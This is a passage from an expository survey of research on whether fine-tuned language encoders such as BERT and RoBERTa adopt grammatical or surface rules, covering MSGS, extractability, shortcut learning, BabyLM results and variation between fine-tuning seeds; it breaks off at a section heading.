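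Each task had 10,000 generated sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. Warstadt and Bowman fine-tuned BERT 20 times per task, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer. They counted a test pair as correct if both labels matched the structural rule, so random guessing would score 25%. In the table, an auxiliary is a helping verb such as "has" or "is".

| Task | Structural rule | Linear rule | Test pairs correct in 20 runs |
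|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The main clause's auxiliary has moved to the front | The last auxiliary has moved to the front | Above 99% in every run |
| Reflexives | The pronoun matches the subject of its own clause | The pronoun matches some earlier noun | Median above 92%, about half in some runs |
| Tense | The relative clause's verb is in the past tense | The first verb is in the past tense | Median above 99%, two runs between 75% and 90% |
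| "Any" | "Any" is in the scope of the negation | The negation comes before "any" | Median about 0%, maximum 32% |

BERT adopted the structural rule in three of the four tasks. Warstadt and Bowman summarise the fourth result as a linear generalisation, but their analysis shows only that BERT missed the correct rule, not which kind of rule it adopted instead. A classifier with the linear rule in the table would accept both sentences in a test pair, since "won't" comes before "any" in both. Only six of the 20 classifiers treated the test pairs consistently, and those six accepted sentences like "Guests who won't meet the hosts bring any gifts" and rejected their acceptable partners. They may have learned to accept "any" near the end of a sentence, which would be a linear rule, or in the main clause, which would be a structural one. People find these sentences difficult too, and often accept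 "any" when an earlier negation does not apply to it.

Could the three successes be luck? Warstadt and Bowman point out that a classifier can label a pair in four ways. If it had learned some unrelated surface rule, and each of the four ways were equally likely, it would match the structural rule in a given task with a probability of 1/4. The chance of this happening in at least three of four tasks would be

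4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256 ≈ 5%

But more surface rules lead to some of the four outcomes than to others. In the question examples above, "singing" directly follows "who" in every unacceptable sentence, in both training and test. A classifier that rejected this odd sequence would get every such pair right without any information about main clauses. Warstadt and Bowman noticed the opposite cue, "who" followed by an auxiliary, and removed it by adding acceptable questions like "Has the man who went seen the cat?" They acknowledge that other cues probably remain. The tense task is better protected from such cues because all its sentences are acceptable and contain no odd sequences.

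They also did not run the same tasks on a network without pretraining. They instead compare BERT with earlier experiments in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. Five of the six architectures without substantial pretraining preferred the linear rule, which suggests that BERT's bias comes from its pretraining text.

### Twenty tasks with two possible rules

To find out how much text that takes, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a larger set of ambiguous tasks and pretrained their own encoders. Their dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks.

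| Feature | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linguistic* | | | |
| Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
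| *Surface* | | | |
| Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Lexical content | Does "the" occur? | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
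| Orthography | Is it in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", the subject is an argument of both predicates, because Sue is the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the event of Sue sleeping, not Sue herself.

The next table shows how one task works. Its linguistic feature is a main verb in the "-ing" form, and its surface feature is the word "the".

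| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
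| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

The correct label always follows the linguistic feature. The surface feature also predicts the label perfectly in the training sentences, but it always predicts the wrong label in the test sentences. The test sentences also come from different templates, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. If a task depends on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses words that do not appear in the training sentences.

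Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues measure the outcome with the *linguistic bias score*, which is the MCC between a classifier's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. A classifier that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If half of the test sentences have each label and the classifier follows the linguistic rule on a share k of both halves, then:

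linguistic bias score = 2k − 1

A score of 0.8 means the classifier follows the linguistic rule 90% of the time. A score near 0 is harder to interpret because the classifier could be mixing the two rules or following neither.

A low score means little if the encoder cannot detect the linguistic feature. The dataset therefore includes nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which only that feature predicts the label. The researchers excluded a model's results at a given training step size if it scored an MCC below 0.7 on the matching control.

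They tested 13 RoBERTa models. They pretrained 12 of them on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the published RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on the nine controls and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, at three step sizes, which took 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs.

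### Detecting a feature and using it

Most models did almost perfectly on most controls, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble with adjectives and the control construction. Even a million words were thus generally enough for a model to separate irregular past-tense verbs from other verbs, or main verbs from embedded ones, once the labels required it.

When a surface feature also predicted the label, all 12 of the models that the researchers had pretrained clearly favoured the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base favoured linguistic rules, and even it adopted the surface rule in many runs. So a bias towards linguistic rules appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. For irregular verbs and main verbs, that is at least a thousand times as much text as the models needed to pass the controls.

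This is the study's central finding, and it matters for acceptability classifiers. Probes and control tasks can show that an encoder has the information to apply a grammatical rule, but not that a classifier will apply it when a simpler rule also fits the labels.

The controls do not prove that the features existed before fine-tuning, which changes the whole encoder and could have helped build them. This is unlikely for irregular verbs. The test verbs do not occur in the fine-tuning sentences, so a model must have learned from its pretraining text that "slept" is a past-tense form.

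The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words also rests on a single model at the upper end, RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text differed in kind as well as amount because it included news, web pages and stories. The models trained on 1 million words were smaller than the others, with 45 million weights instead of 125 million. The nine models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words have the same size and the same mix of text, so neither difference affects the trend across them.

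### How many counterexamples it takes

Real training sets usually contain some sentences that contradict a shortcut. To imitate this, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues used a method called *inoculation*, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences on which the surface rule fails. Inoculation can also reveal differences between models that all follow the surface rule when nothing contradicts it, because a model with a weaker surface bias should stop following the rule after fewer counterexamples.

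| Pretraining text | Without counterexamples | Share at which linguistic rules take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | mixed, leaning linguistic | already under way at 0% |

For the billion-word models, the change therefore comes when between 10 and 30 of every 10,000 sentences fit only one of the two rules and the rest fit both.

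Individual tasks differ from these overall figures. In the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on a million words eventually stopped using the title-case rule but never adopted the linguistic one, so counterexamples can remove a shortcut without leading the model to adopt the intended rule.

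### Title case wins and length loses

The models were strongly biased toward rules based on title case over linguistic rules, and less strongly toward rules based on the presence of "the" or the order of "the" and "a". Even without any counterexamples, most models adopted the linguistic rule over one based on sentence length.

With one of these cues, the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature even in tasks where the cue predicted the label perfectly. None of the models with less pretraining did so.

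One likely reason for the contrast between title case and length is that capital letters change nearly every token, whereas a length rule requires the network to count tokens and compare the total with a threshold. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues caution against drawing similar conclusions about the linguistic features, because four features are a very small sample of grammar. They had also excluded several candidates that their models could not detect. One was whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, which only RoBERTa-base could learn even in a control task.

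### Predicting the choice from extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that two quantities determine whether a model adopts a shortcut or a linguistic rule. One is how easily the pretrained network can learn to detect each feature, which they call *extractability*. The other is how much evidence the training set contains against the shortcut.

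They measure extractability by the *minimum description length*, or MDL. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a list of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones have the feature. The sender transmits the answers in blocks, each larger than the ones before. The first block costs one bit per sentence. Both sides then train a classifier on the answers transmitted so far and use its predictions to encode the next block more compactly. With n₁ sentences in the first block, and pᵢ₋₁ standing for the classifier trained on all blocks before block i, the total cost is

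MDL = n₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ in block i −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(y | x)

Encoding an answer takes about 0.015 bits if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, and a full bit if the probability is 0.5. If the classifier learns the feature from a few examples, almost all the later answers take a small fraction of a bit each, and the total is small. The classifier here is the whole encoder with an output layer, fine-tuned in the usual way, not a probe on frozen vectors.

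The relative extractability of the intended feature t and the shortcut s is MDL(s) / MDL(t), which is above 1 when t is easier to learn. Evidence against the shortcut is the share of training sentences that have s but not t, all of which are labeled "unacceptable". For example, if the shortcut is to accept any sentence with "no" or "not", then "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" counts as evidence because it contains "not" but is unacceptable. Inoculation in MSGS is slightly different because it also adds sentences that have the linguistic feature but not the surface one.

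Unlike MSGS, these experiments use acceptability labels throughout. Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets: seven on subject-verb agreement, four on words like "any", and nine on question words and their gaps ("I know what you recognized" but not "I know that you recognized"). Most paired the grammatical rule with a shortcut such as sentence length, tense, certain words, or the number of a noun. Each started with 2,000 training sentences on which the rule and the shortcut agreed. The researchers then added examples on which the two disagreed, raising their share in steps from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the classifier's F-score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) exceeded 0.99.

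| Model | Rank correlation between relative extractability and evidence needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Older recurrent network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The correlations are negative because a classifier needs less evidence to adopt the grammatical rule when the rule is easy to extract relative to the shortcut. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could adopt it without any training sentences that contradicted the shortcut. When it was much harder, they adopted it only if such sentences made up a large share of the training data, even though BERT and T5 learned all 20 rules almost perfectly when no shortcut competed with them.

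For RoBERTa, the shortcut's MDL alone predicts the evidence needed almost as well as the ratio does (−0.73), while the grammatical rule's MDL predicts it poorly (0.14). In these datasets, the difficulty of the shortcut seems to matter more than that of the grammatical rule. This may be because the shortcuts varied more in difficulty than the three grammatical rules did.

The individual measurements for BERT are informative too:

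| Grammatical rule | Shortcut | Bits for the rule | Bits for the shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 113 | 305 | 2.7 |
| Agreement | Sentence starts with a word such as "often" | 150 | 12 | 0.08 |
| "Any" and "ever" | Sentence contains "no" or "not" | 225 | 46 | 0.20 |
| "Any" and "ever" | Sentence is in the present tense | 220 | 14 | 0.06 |
| Question word and gap | Sentence is long | 443 | 28 | 0.06 |

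For BERT, the nearest-noun rule was harder to extract than the subject rule, under which the verb agrees with its subject. This was also true in a harder version with more nouns before the verb, where the ratio was 1.8. An encoder like BERT should therefore need little or no evidence to choose the subject rule over the nearest-noun rule. A word that happens to start acceptable sentences is a much greater risk than the nearest-noun rule.

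Length was among the easiest cues for BERT here, but in MSGS it was the cue models were least likely to adopt. These results need not conflict, because the datasets differ in how they vary length and in what else changes with it. In MSGS, the length threshold also depended on the task, and the researchers adjusted length by adding clauses. Together, the results show that no fixed ranking of cues carries over between training sets.

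Lovering and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causation. Establishing it would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for instance by training the encoder on another task, and checking whether the model's use of the feature changes as predicted. T5 may have needed more evidence than the other models because the researchers gave it a classification layer, although it had learned to answer in text.

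The pattern also appears outside classification. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it did not. In three of their tasks, from the easiest target feature to the hardest, the model stopped relying on the shortcut only when 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts contradicted it.

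### When an easy cue beats a more reliable one

In the ambiguous experiments without counterexamples, both rules fit the training data perfectly. Real shortcuts are usually less reliable than the intended criterion, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a classifier may adopt them anyway. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

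They generated inputs from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, much as a cue becomes more prominent when it appears in every word. Because some reliance on a correlated cue is reasonable, they then compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

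When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature, and networks with only linear units showed relatively little bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derive this result mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the amplification of a feature, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The predictivity is then Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the shortcut has more influence than the core feature if

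a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

A feature that is 90% predictive has μ = 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification reaches about 1.24 times that of the other. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the formula indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

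This account suggests that pretraining affects fine-tuning by changing which features are available when labelled training begins. The MSGS results fit this reading, in which more pretraining text makes grammatical features prominent enough to compete with a word like "the". But Hermann and colleagues tested generated vectors and images, including bird photographs whose backgrounds served as a cue, and did not test language. Their theory also describes networks far simpler than an encoder.

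### MSGS in the BabyLM challenges

The most extensive later use of MSGS was in the first BabyLM challenge in 2023, a competition to pretrain language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. The organisers released MSGS as a hidden task two weeks before the results were due. They kept six of the 20 ambiguous tasks. *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data* (Chobey and colleagues, 2023) describes these six as combining three linguistic features with two surface features: the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". The organisers also added five control tasks but no inoculation.

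*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists the results for the leading entries and two much larger models:

| Model | Pretraining text | CoLA score | Average linguistic bias score | Range over the six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.96 to 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.95 to 0.46 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.59 | 0.10 | −0.53 to 0.97 |
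| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.35 to 0.88 |
| OPT-125M | 100 million words | 0.36 | −0.39 | −0.99 to 0.35 |

A good CoLA score evidently does not guarantee a bias towards linguistic rules. RoBERTa-base did slightly better than ELC-BERT on CoLA but followed surface rules much more often. Llama 2 is less comparable because the organisers fine-tuned it on MSGS but only prompted it with examples for CoLA.

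The two positive averages also complicate the idea that a model needs more than a billion words. ELC-BERT and Contextualizer started from only 100 million words, but ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes over its text and Contextualizer recombined its text into 40 versions. The amount of training may therefore matter as much as the amount of distinct text. ELC-BERT also has a different architecture from RoBERTa, so its result doesn't show whether the additional training or the architecture was responsible.

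RoBERTa-base's negative average conflicts with the 2020 study, in which the same model leaned towards linguistic rules. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference, since the challenge left out sentence length, the cue that linguistic rules beat most easily. It does not explain the score of −0.95 for main verbs against the word "the", because RoBERTa-base usually chose the linguistic rule on this kind of task in the 2020 study. The challenge also used its own training settings and removed sentences with words rare in its small corpus. If changes like these can reverse a result, the linguistic bias score measures the whole training procedure and not just the encoder.

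Published MSGS scores also differ in which tasks they include, so they aren't always comparable. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives RoBERTa-base an overall score of 0.24 instead of −0.37, apparently because it averages in the five control tasks, on which models score close to 1. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina and colleagues, 2023), from one of the competing teams, likewise reports scores above 0.9 on most controls and lower scores on ambiguous tasks.

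Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, criticised the challenge for using the same sentences for validation and testing, which lets a team choose its training settings by the test results. This is a particular problem for MSGS because validation sentences are supposed to resemble the training data, and ambiguous data cannot be used to tell which rule a classifier has learned. A team that selects settings on the disambiguating sentences uses information that the design is meant to withhold.

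The challenge's standard tests no longer include MSGS. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) lists seven fine-tuning tasks for the 2025 round. They cover question answering, inference, paraphrase and pronoun resolution, but do not include MSGS or CoLA. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the same seven for 2026. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), much of the evaluation still consists of comparing the probabilities of two texts without fine-tuning. Such comparisons test what a model learned in pretraining, but not which rule it adopts when labelled examples fit several.

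### From templates to CoLA

All of these language experiments except the film review study use sentences generated from templates, and most give the classifier one shortcut at a time. The labels in MSGS also mark properties like the presence of an adjective, rather than acceptability. An encoder might apply grammar more readily to acceptability labels, because pretraining already gives it some general information about which sentences are ungrammatical. The results for reflexives and questions are consistent with this, but those for "any" are not.

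CoLA's word patterns predict the labels only weakly, so no single surface cue fits its training set as well as the cues in these experiments fit theirs. But each grammatical rule applies to only a small part of the corpus, and a cue that works across many constructions could still help the classifier.

By a rough estimate, 26 of CoLA's 8,551 training sentences, or 0.3%, contradict the nearest-noun agreement rule. The billion-word models in MSGS switched to linguistic rules at about that level, and RoBERTa-base generally needed a smaller share. BERT also extracts true agreement more easily than agreement with the nearest noun. A modern encoder fine-tuned on CoLA will therefore probably learn to check the subject. There is less reason to expect it to learn the grammatical rule for words like "any", because that rule was five to sixteen times as hard for BERT to extract as a shortcut based on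 negation words or tense.

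## Why equally accurate training runs generalise differently

An encoder's average preference for one rule can hide large differences between runs. On the reflexives task, for instance, most of the 20 BERT runs followed the structural rule, but some got only about half of the test pairs right.

### What differs between two runs

Researchers usually start every run from the same downloaded encoder, but a random seed determines the output layer's starting weights, the order of the sentences in each pass, and which values inside the network dropout sets to zero at each update (often a tenth of them).

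The output layer is tiny, but its starting weights affect the whole encoder. Write the correct answer as two numbers y (1 for the right label, 0 for the other) and let p be the two probabilities the classifier gives. The gradient that tells the training program how to change the sentence vector h is then

Wᵀ(p − y)

W is random at the start, so the first updates move the sentence vectors in a direction that depends on chance.

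Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two of these sources by fine-tuning the larger BERT on CoLA 625 times, once for each combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 sentence orders. The standard deviation of the MCC was 0.101 across all runs. It still averaged 0.090 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.095 among runs with the same order, so fixing one source leaves most of the variation. Trying many seeds produced a best score of 67.6 (MCC × 100), close to RoBERTa's published 68.0. Earlier papers had reported 60.6 and 62.1 for the same BERT model.

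On a film-review task with 67,000 training sentences, the standard deviation was only 0.003, though this was for accuracy rather than MCC. Small datasets tend to give less stable results, but the correlation is weak. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found that, across 13 tasks, the correlation between training size and the spread of results was −0.25.

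### Runs that never learn the task

Much of the spread on CoLA comes from runs that fail completely. Warstadt and Bowman, for example, excluded five of 20 runs because their MCC was 0. The other 15 had a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.032. Including the five failures would have lowered the mean to 0.44 and raised the standard deviation to about 0.25.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, got almost the same figures from 25 runs with BERT's standard recipe, with a mean of 0.456 and a standard deviation of 0.256. They examined failed runs on a small inference dataset and found that the loss hardly fell even on the training examples. The gradients in the lower layers had shrunk almost to zero, so training changed only the top of the network. On CoLA, a classifier that gave every sentence a 70.5% chance of being acceptable would have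 a loss of about 0.61, so a run stuck near that level has learned only the proportion of labels.

The standard recipe makes this more likely because its early steps are too large. It uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero, and the usual correction for that multiplies the step size at update t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. BERT's original recipe omits it, which makes the first hundred steps three to seven times as large. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. The standard deviation of CoLA scores across runs fell from 0.256 to 0.018, and the mean rose to 0.621. The best score rose only from 0.646 to 0.653, so the new recipe mainly reduced the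 number of failed runs.

They also tested whether a shortage of data causes the failures. When they trained on 1,000 CoLA sentences for three passes, or about 190 updates, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same sentences for the roughly 1,600 updates used with the full dataset, only one of 25 runs failed. The extra failures therefore came from stopping too soon, although the average score was still lower than with the full dataset.

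Failed runs are easy to spot, and Dodge and colleagues could identify them on CoLA halfway through the first pass through the training data. The smaller BERT rarely has this problem. A failed run also provides no evidence about which rule an encoder prefers, because the model has not learned any rule that distinguishes one sentence from another.

### Equal scores, different answers

Successful runs can have nearly equal scores and still disagree about individual sentences. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on CoLA with five seeds and got a mean MCC of 0.645, with a standard deviation of 0.006. On average, two runs gave the same label to 94.2% of the 1,043 development sentences and disagreed on about 60. Both were right on 82.5% and both wrong on 11.7%, so about four fifths of one run's errors recurred in the other.

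If chance alone decided which run got each of those 60 sentences right, the two totals would typically differ by about eight sentences, or two points of MCC. The actual differences were smaller, so these scores give no evidence that one run was better overall than another.

Not all variation between runs is this harmless. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of the smaller and larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in quality.

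An overall score also does not show which constructions the runs disagree on. Disagreements on 60 sentences matter little if they are scattered over many constructions, but if all 60 involve the same one, the runs may have learned different rules for it.

### One hundred BERTs and word overlap

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports differences of this second kind. The task was inference rather than acceptability, so the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of several hundred thousand sentence pairs, varying only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

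In MNLI, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually follows from it. A classifier can exploit this by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap. The researchers therefore also used HANS, a set of generated sentence pairs, including many where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Test pairs | Example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
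| MNLI's own development set | | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse saw the judge → The judge saw the nurse | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the judge saw the cook → The cook saw the judge | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse saw the cook who the judge called → The cook called the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The nurse saw the cook and the judge → The cook saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
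| Passive | The nurse was seen by the judge → The nurse saw the judge | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five kinds of overlap pair | | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Runs that scored within about a point of each other on MNLI differed by up to 66 points on sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects. Every run scored at least 93% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. Guessing would score 50% on the swapped pairs, so even the best run had not mastered them and had only relied less on the overlap shortcut.

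The way researchers build such tests contributes to the spread. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out that generated examples are very similar, so a classifier's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together. For a large set of equally hard items, let q be the average accuracy over runs and ρ the average correlation between two items. The standard deviation between runs is then about

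√[q(1 − q)ρ]

For the swapped pairs, q is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.17, which implies a ρ of about 0.19. The formula no longer includes the number of items, so adding thousands more swapped pairs would not make a single run's score more representative.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. They propose using training data with more varied constructions, or models with stronger inductive biases. Even a dataset as large as MNLI does not solve the problem if its examples seldom contradict the shortcut. CoLA classifiers may be less exposed to this particular shortcut, since a model that ignores word order does very poorly on CoLA. They could still differ from one another on constructions that CoLA's few thousand sentences barely cover.

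### Straight lines between two classifiers

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined whether runs that generalise differently also end up in different regions of the space of possible weights. Take two classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂. Every point on the straight line between them is another classifier:

w(a) = (1 − a)w₁ + a w₂, with a between 0 and 1

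At a = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. If the loss L stays low along the whole line, the two classifiers lie in the same *basin*, a connected region of low loss. If it rises in between, there is a *loss barrier* with the height

B = maximum over a of L(w(a)) − [(1 − a)L(w₁) + a L(w₂)]

*BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier in nearly the same way, as the peak loss minus the plain average of the two end losses. If the end losses are 0.40 and 0.44 and the loss peaks at 0.60 halfway, the barrier is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18.

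This measure can miss a barrier between two low points on the line. If the loss along the line runs 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, it never exceeds its value at the ends, so B is zero. But the loss rises by 0.10 between the two points at 0.30. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the *convexity gap*. They estimated it for every pair of classifiers from the loss on 512 in-domain examples at eleven points along the line, then grouped classifiers with small gaps between them into clusters. For MNLI, they reused McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT classifiers.

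| Training task | Runs in larger and smaller cluster | In-domain score, larger and smaller | Score on new kinds of examples, larger and smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, inference | 88, 12 | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% (overlap pairs) |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 100 in all | F-score 0.879, 0.872 | F-score 0.436, 0.424 (reordered words) |
| CoLA, acceptability | 47, 1 | MCC 0.601, 0.600 | MCC 0.537, 0.576 (new publications) |

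On MNLI, the 12 runs in the smaller cluster mostly treated sentences as unordered sets of words. They tended to do better than the others on a different kind of misleading sentence pair, in which the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. The runs in the larger cluster therefore seem to have learned more about sentence structure, including the wrong rule that a sentence implies each of its clauses.

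The cluster means and standard deviations imply that basin membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the 100 BERTs' scores on overlap pairs. Membership identifies a group of very poor runs, but most of the spread lies within the larger cluster. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the relationship when it describes sorting the models by basin as essentially equivalent to sorting them by these scores.

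The clusters also score differently in-domain. The differences are small in absolute terms, but on QQP the in-domain gap is seven standard deviations of the larger cluster, compared with only 2.4 on reordered questions. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the in-domain differences and note that they measured in-domain scores on the same data as the convexity gaps, which may exaggerate the link between the two. The clause trap is their best evidence against simply dividing runs into good and bad, because runs that do better on it tend to have lower in-domain accuracy.

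More training does not always move a classifier to the better basin. On QQP, classifiers near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved into the better one, while those in the middle of the worse cluster became more firmly part of it.

### One unusual run on CoLA

The CoLA result is much weaker. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT 48 times for six passes, varying only the order of the sentences. They chose a training script that gave more pronounced barriers than the one they used for QQP. Even so, one run accounted for all the substantial gaps. That run had the highest out-of-domain score and an average in-domain score. They take this as a sign that CoLA also has separate basins for different ways of generalising.

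The run's lead of 0.039 corresponds to seven or eight of the 516 out-of-domain sentences. The run scored 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but if scores follow a bell curve, the best of 48 runs would score at least that high about one time in five. It is more interesting that the run with the barriers also had the top score, which would happen by chance about one time in 48. This is a reason to repeat the experiment with several hundred runs, but it isn't evidence of two strategies. The analysis also doesn't identify the constructions on which the unusual run did better. On MNLI, RoBERTa showed no clear clusters, so basins of this kind may be less common in encoders with more pretraining.

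In the other 47 runs, CoLA scores varied slightly less out-of-domain (standard deviation 0.015) than in-domain (0.017). The average score fell by 0.064 from in-domain to out-of-domain, about four times either standard deviation, so the drop on new publications is common to most runs and isn't explained by the choice of seed. The results probably differ from those on the overlap pairs because CoLA's six held-out publications cover many constructions, and a run that does badly on one construction may do well on another.

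### Runs that settle and runs that keep changing

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) shows how the training data can make outcomes unpredictable. The researchers trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main clause's "does" to the front, while a linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Both rules fit all the training questions. The networks also had to copy statements, and the researchers varied which ones. Some were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, and others had one at the end.

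All 50 seeds reached 100% on familiar kinds of questions, whatever the mix of training data. No run learned the correct rule without centre-embedded statements, but most did when the statements were mostly centre-embedded. With more even mixtures, some runs settled near 100% or near 0% on the disambiguating questions. The rest swung up and down throughout training while their in-domain accuracy stayed perfect, so their final scores depended on when training stopped.

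The number of sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than 5, networks memorised the structures. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, nearly all settled on the correct rule. These networks had a vocabulary of 72 words and no pretraining, so the thresholds do not carry over to BERT on CoLA. But CoLA also mixes simple and complex sentences and has only a few examples of many constructions, which are the conditions that produced instability in these networks.

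When runs fall into two groups, their average score may not describe any of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a split in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. The researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, then retrained the model with 80 different random seeds on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of runs scored close to 0% because they had not learned the answer format. The other group scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, or the model was three times as large, all the runs reached about 25%.

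### The seed of the pretraining run

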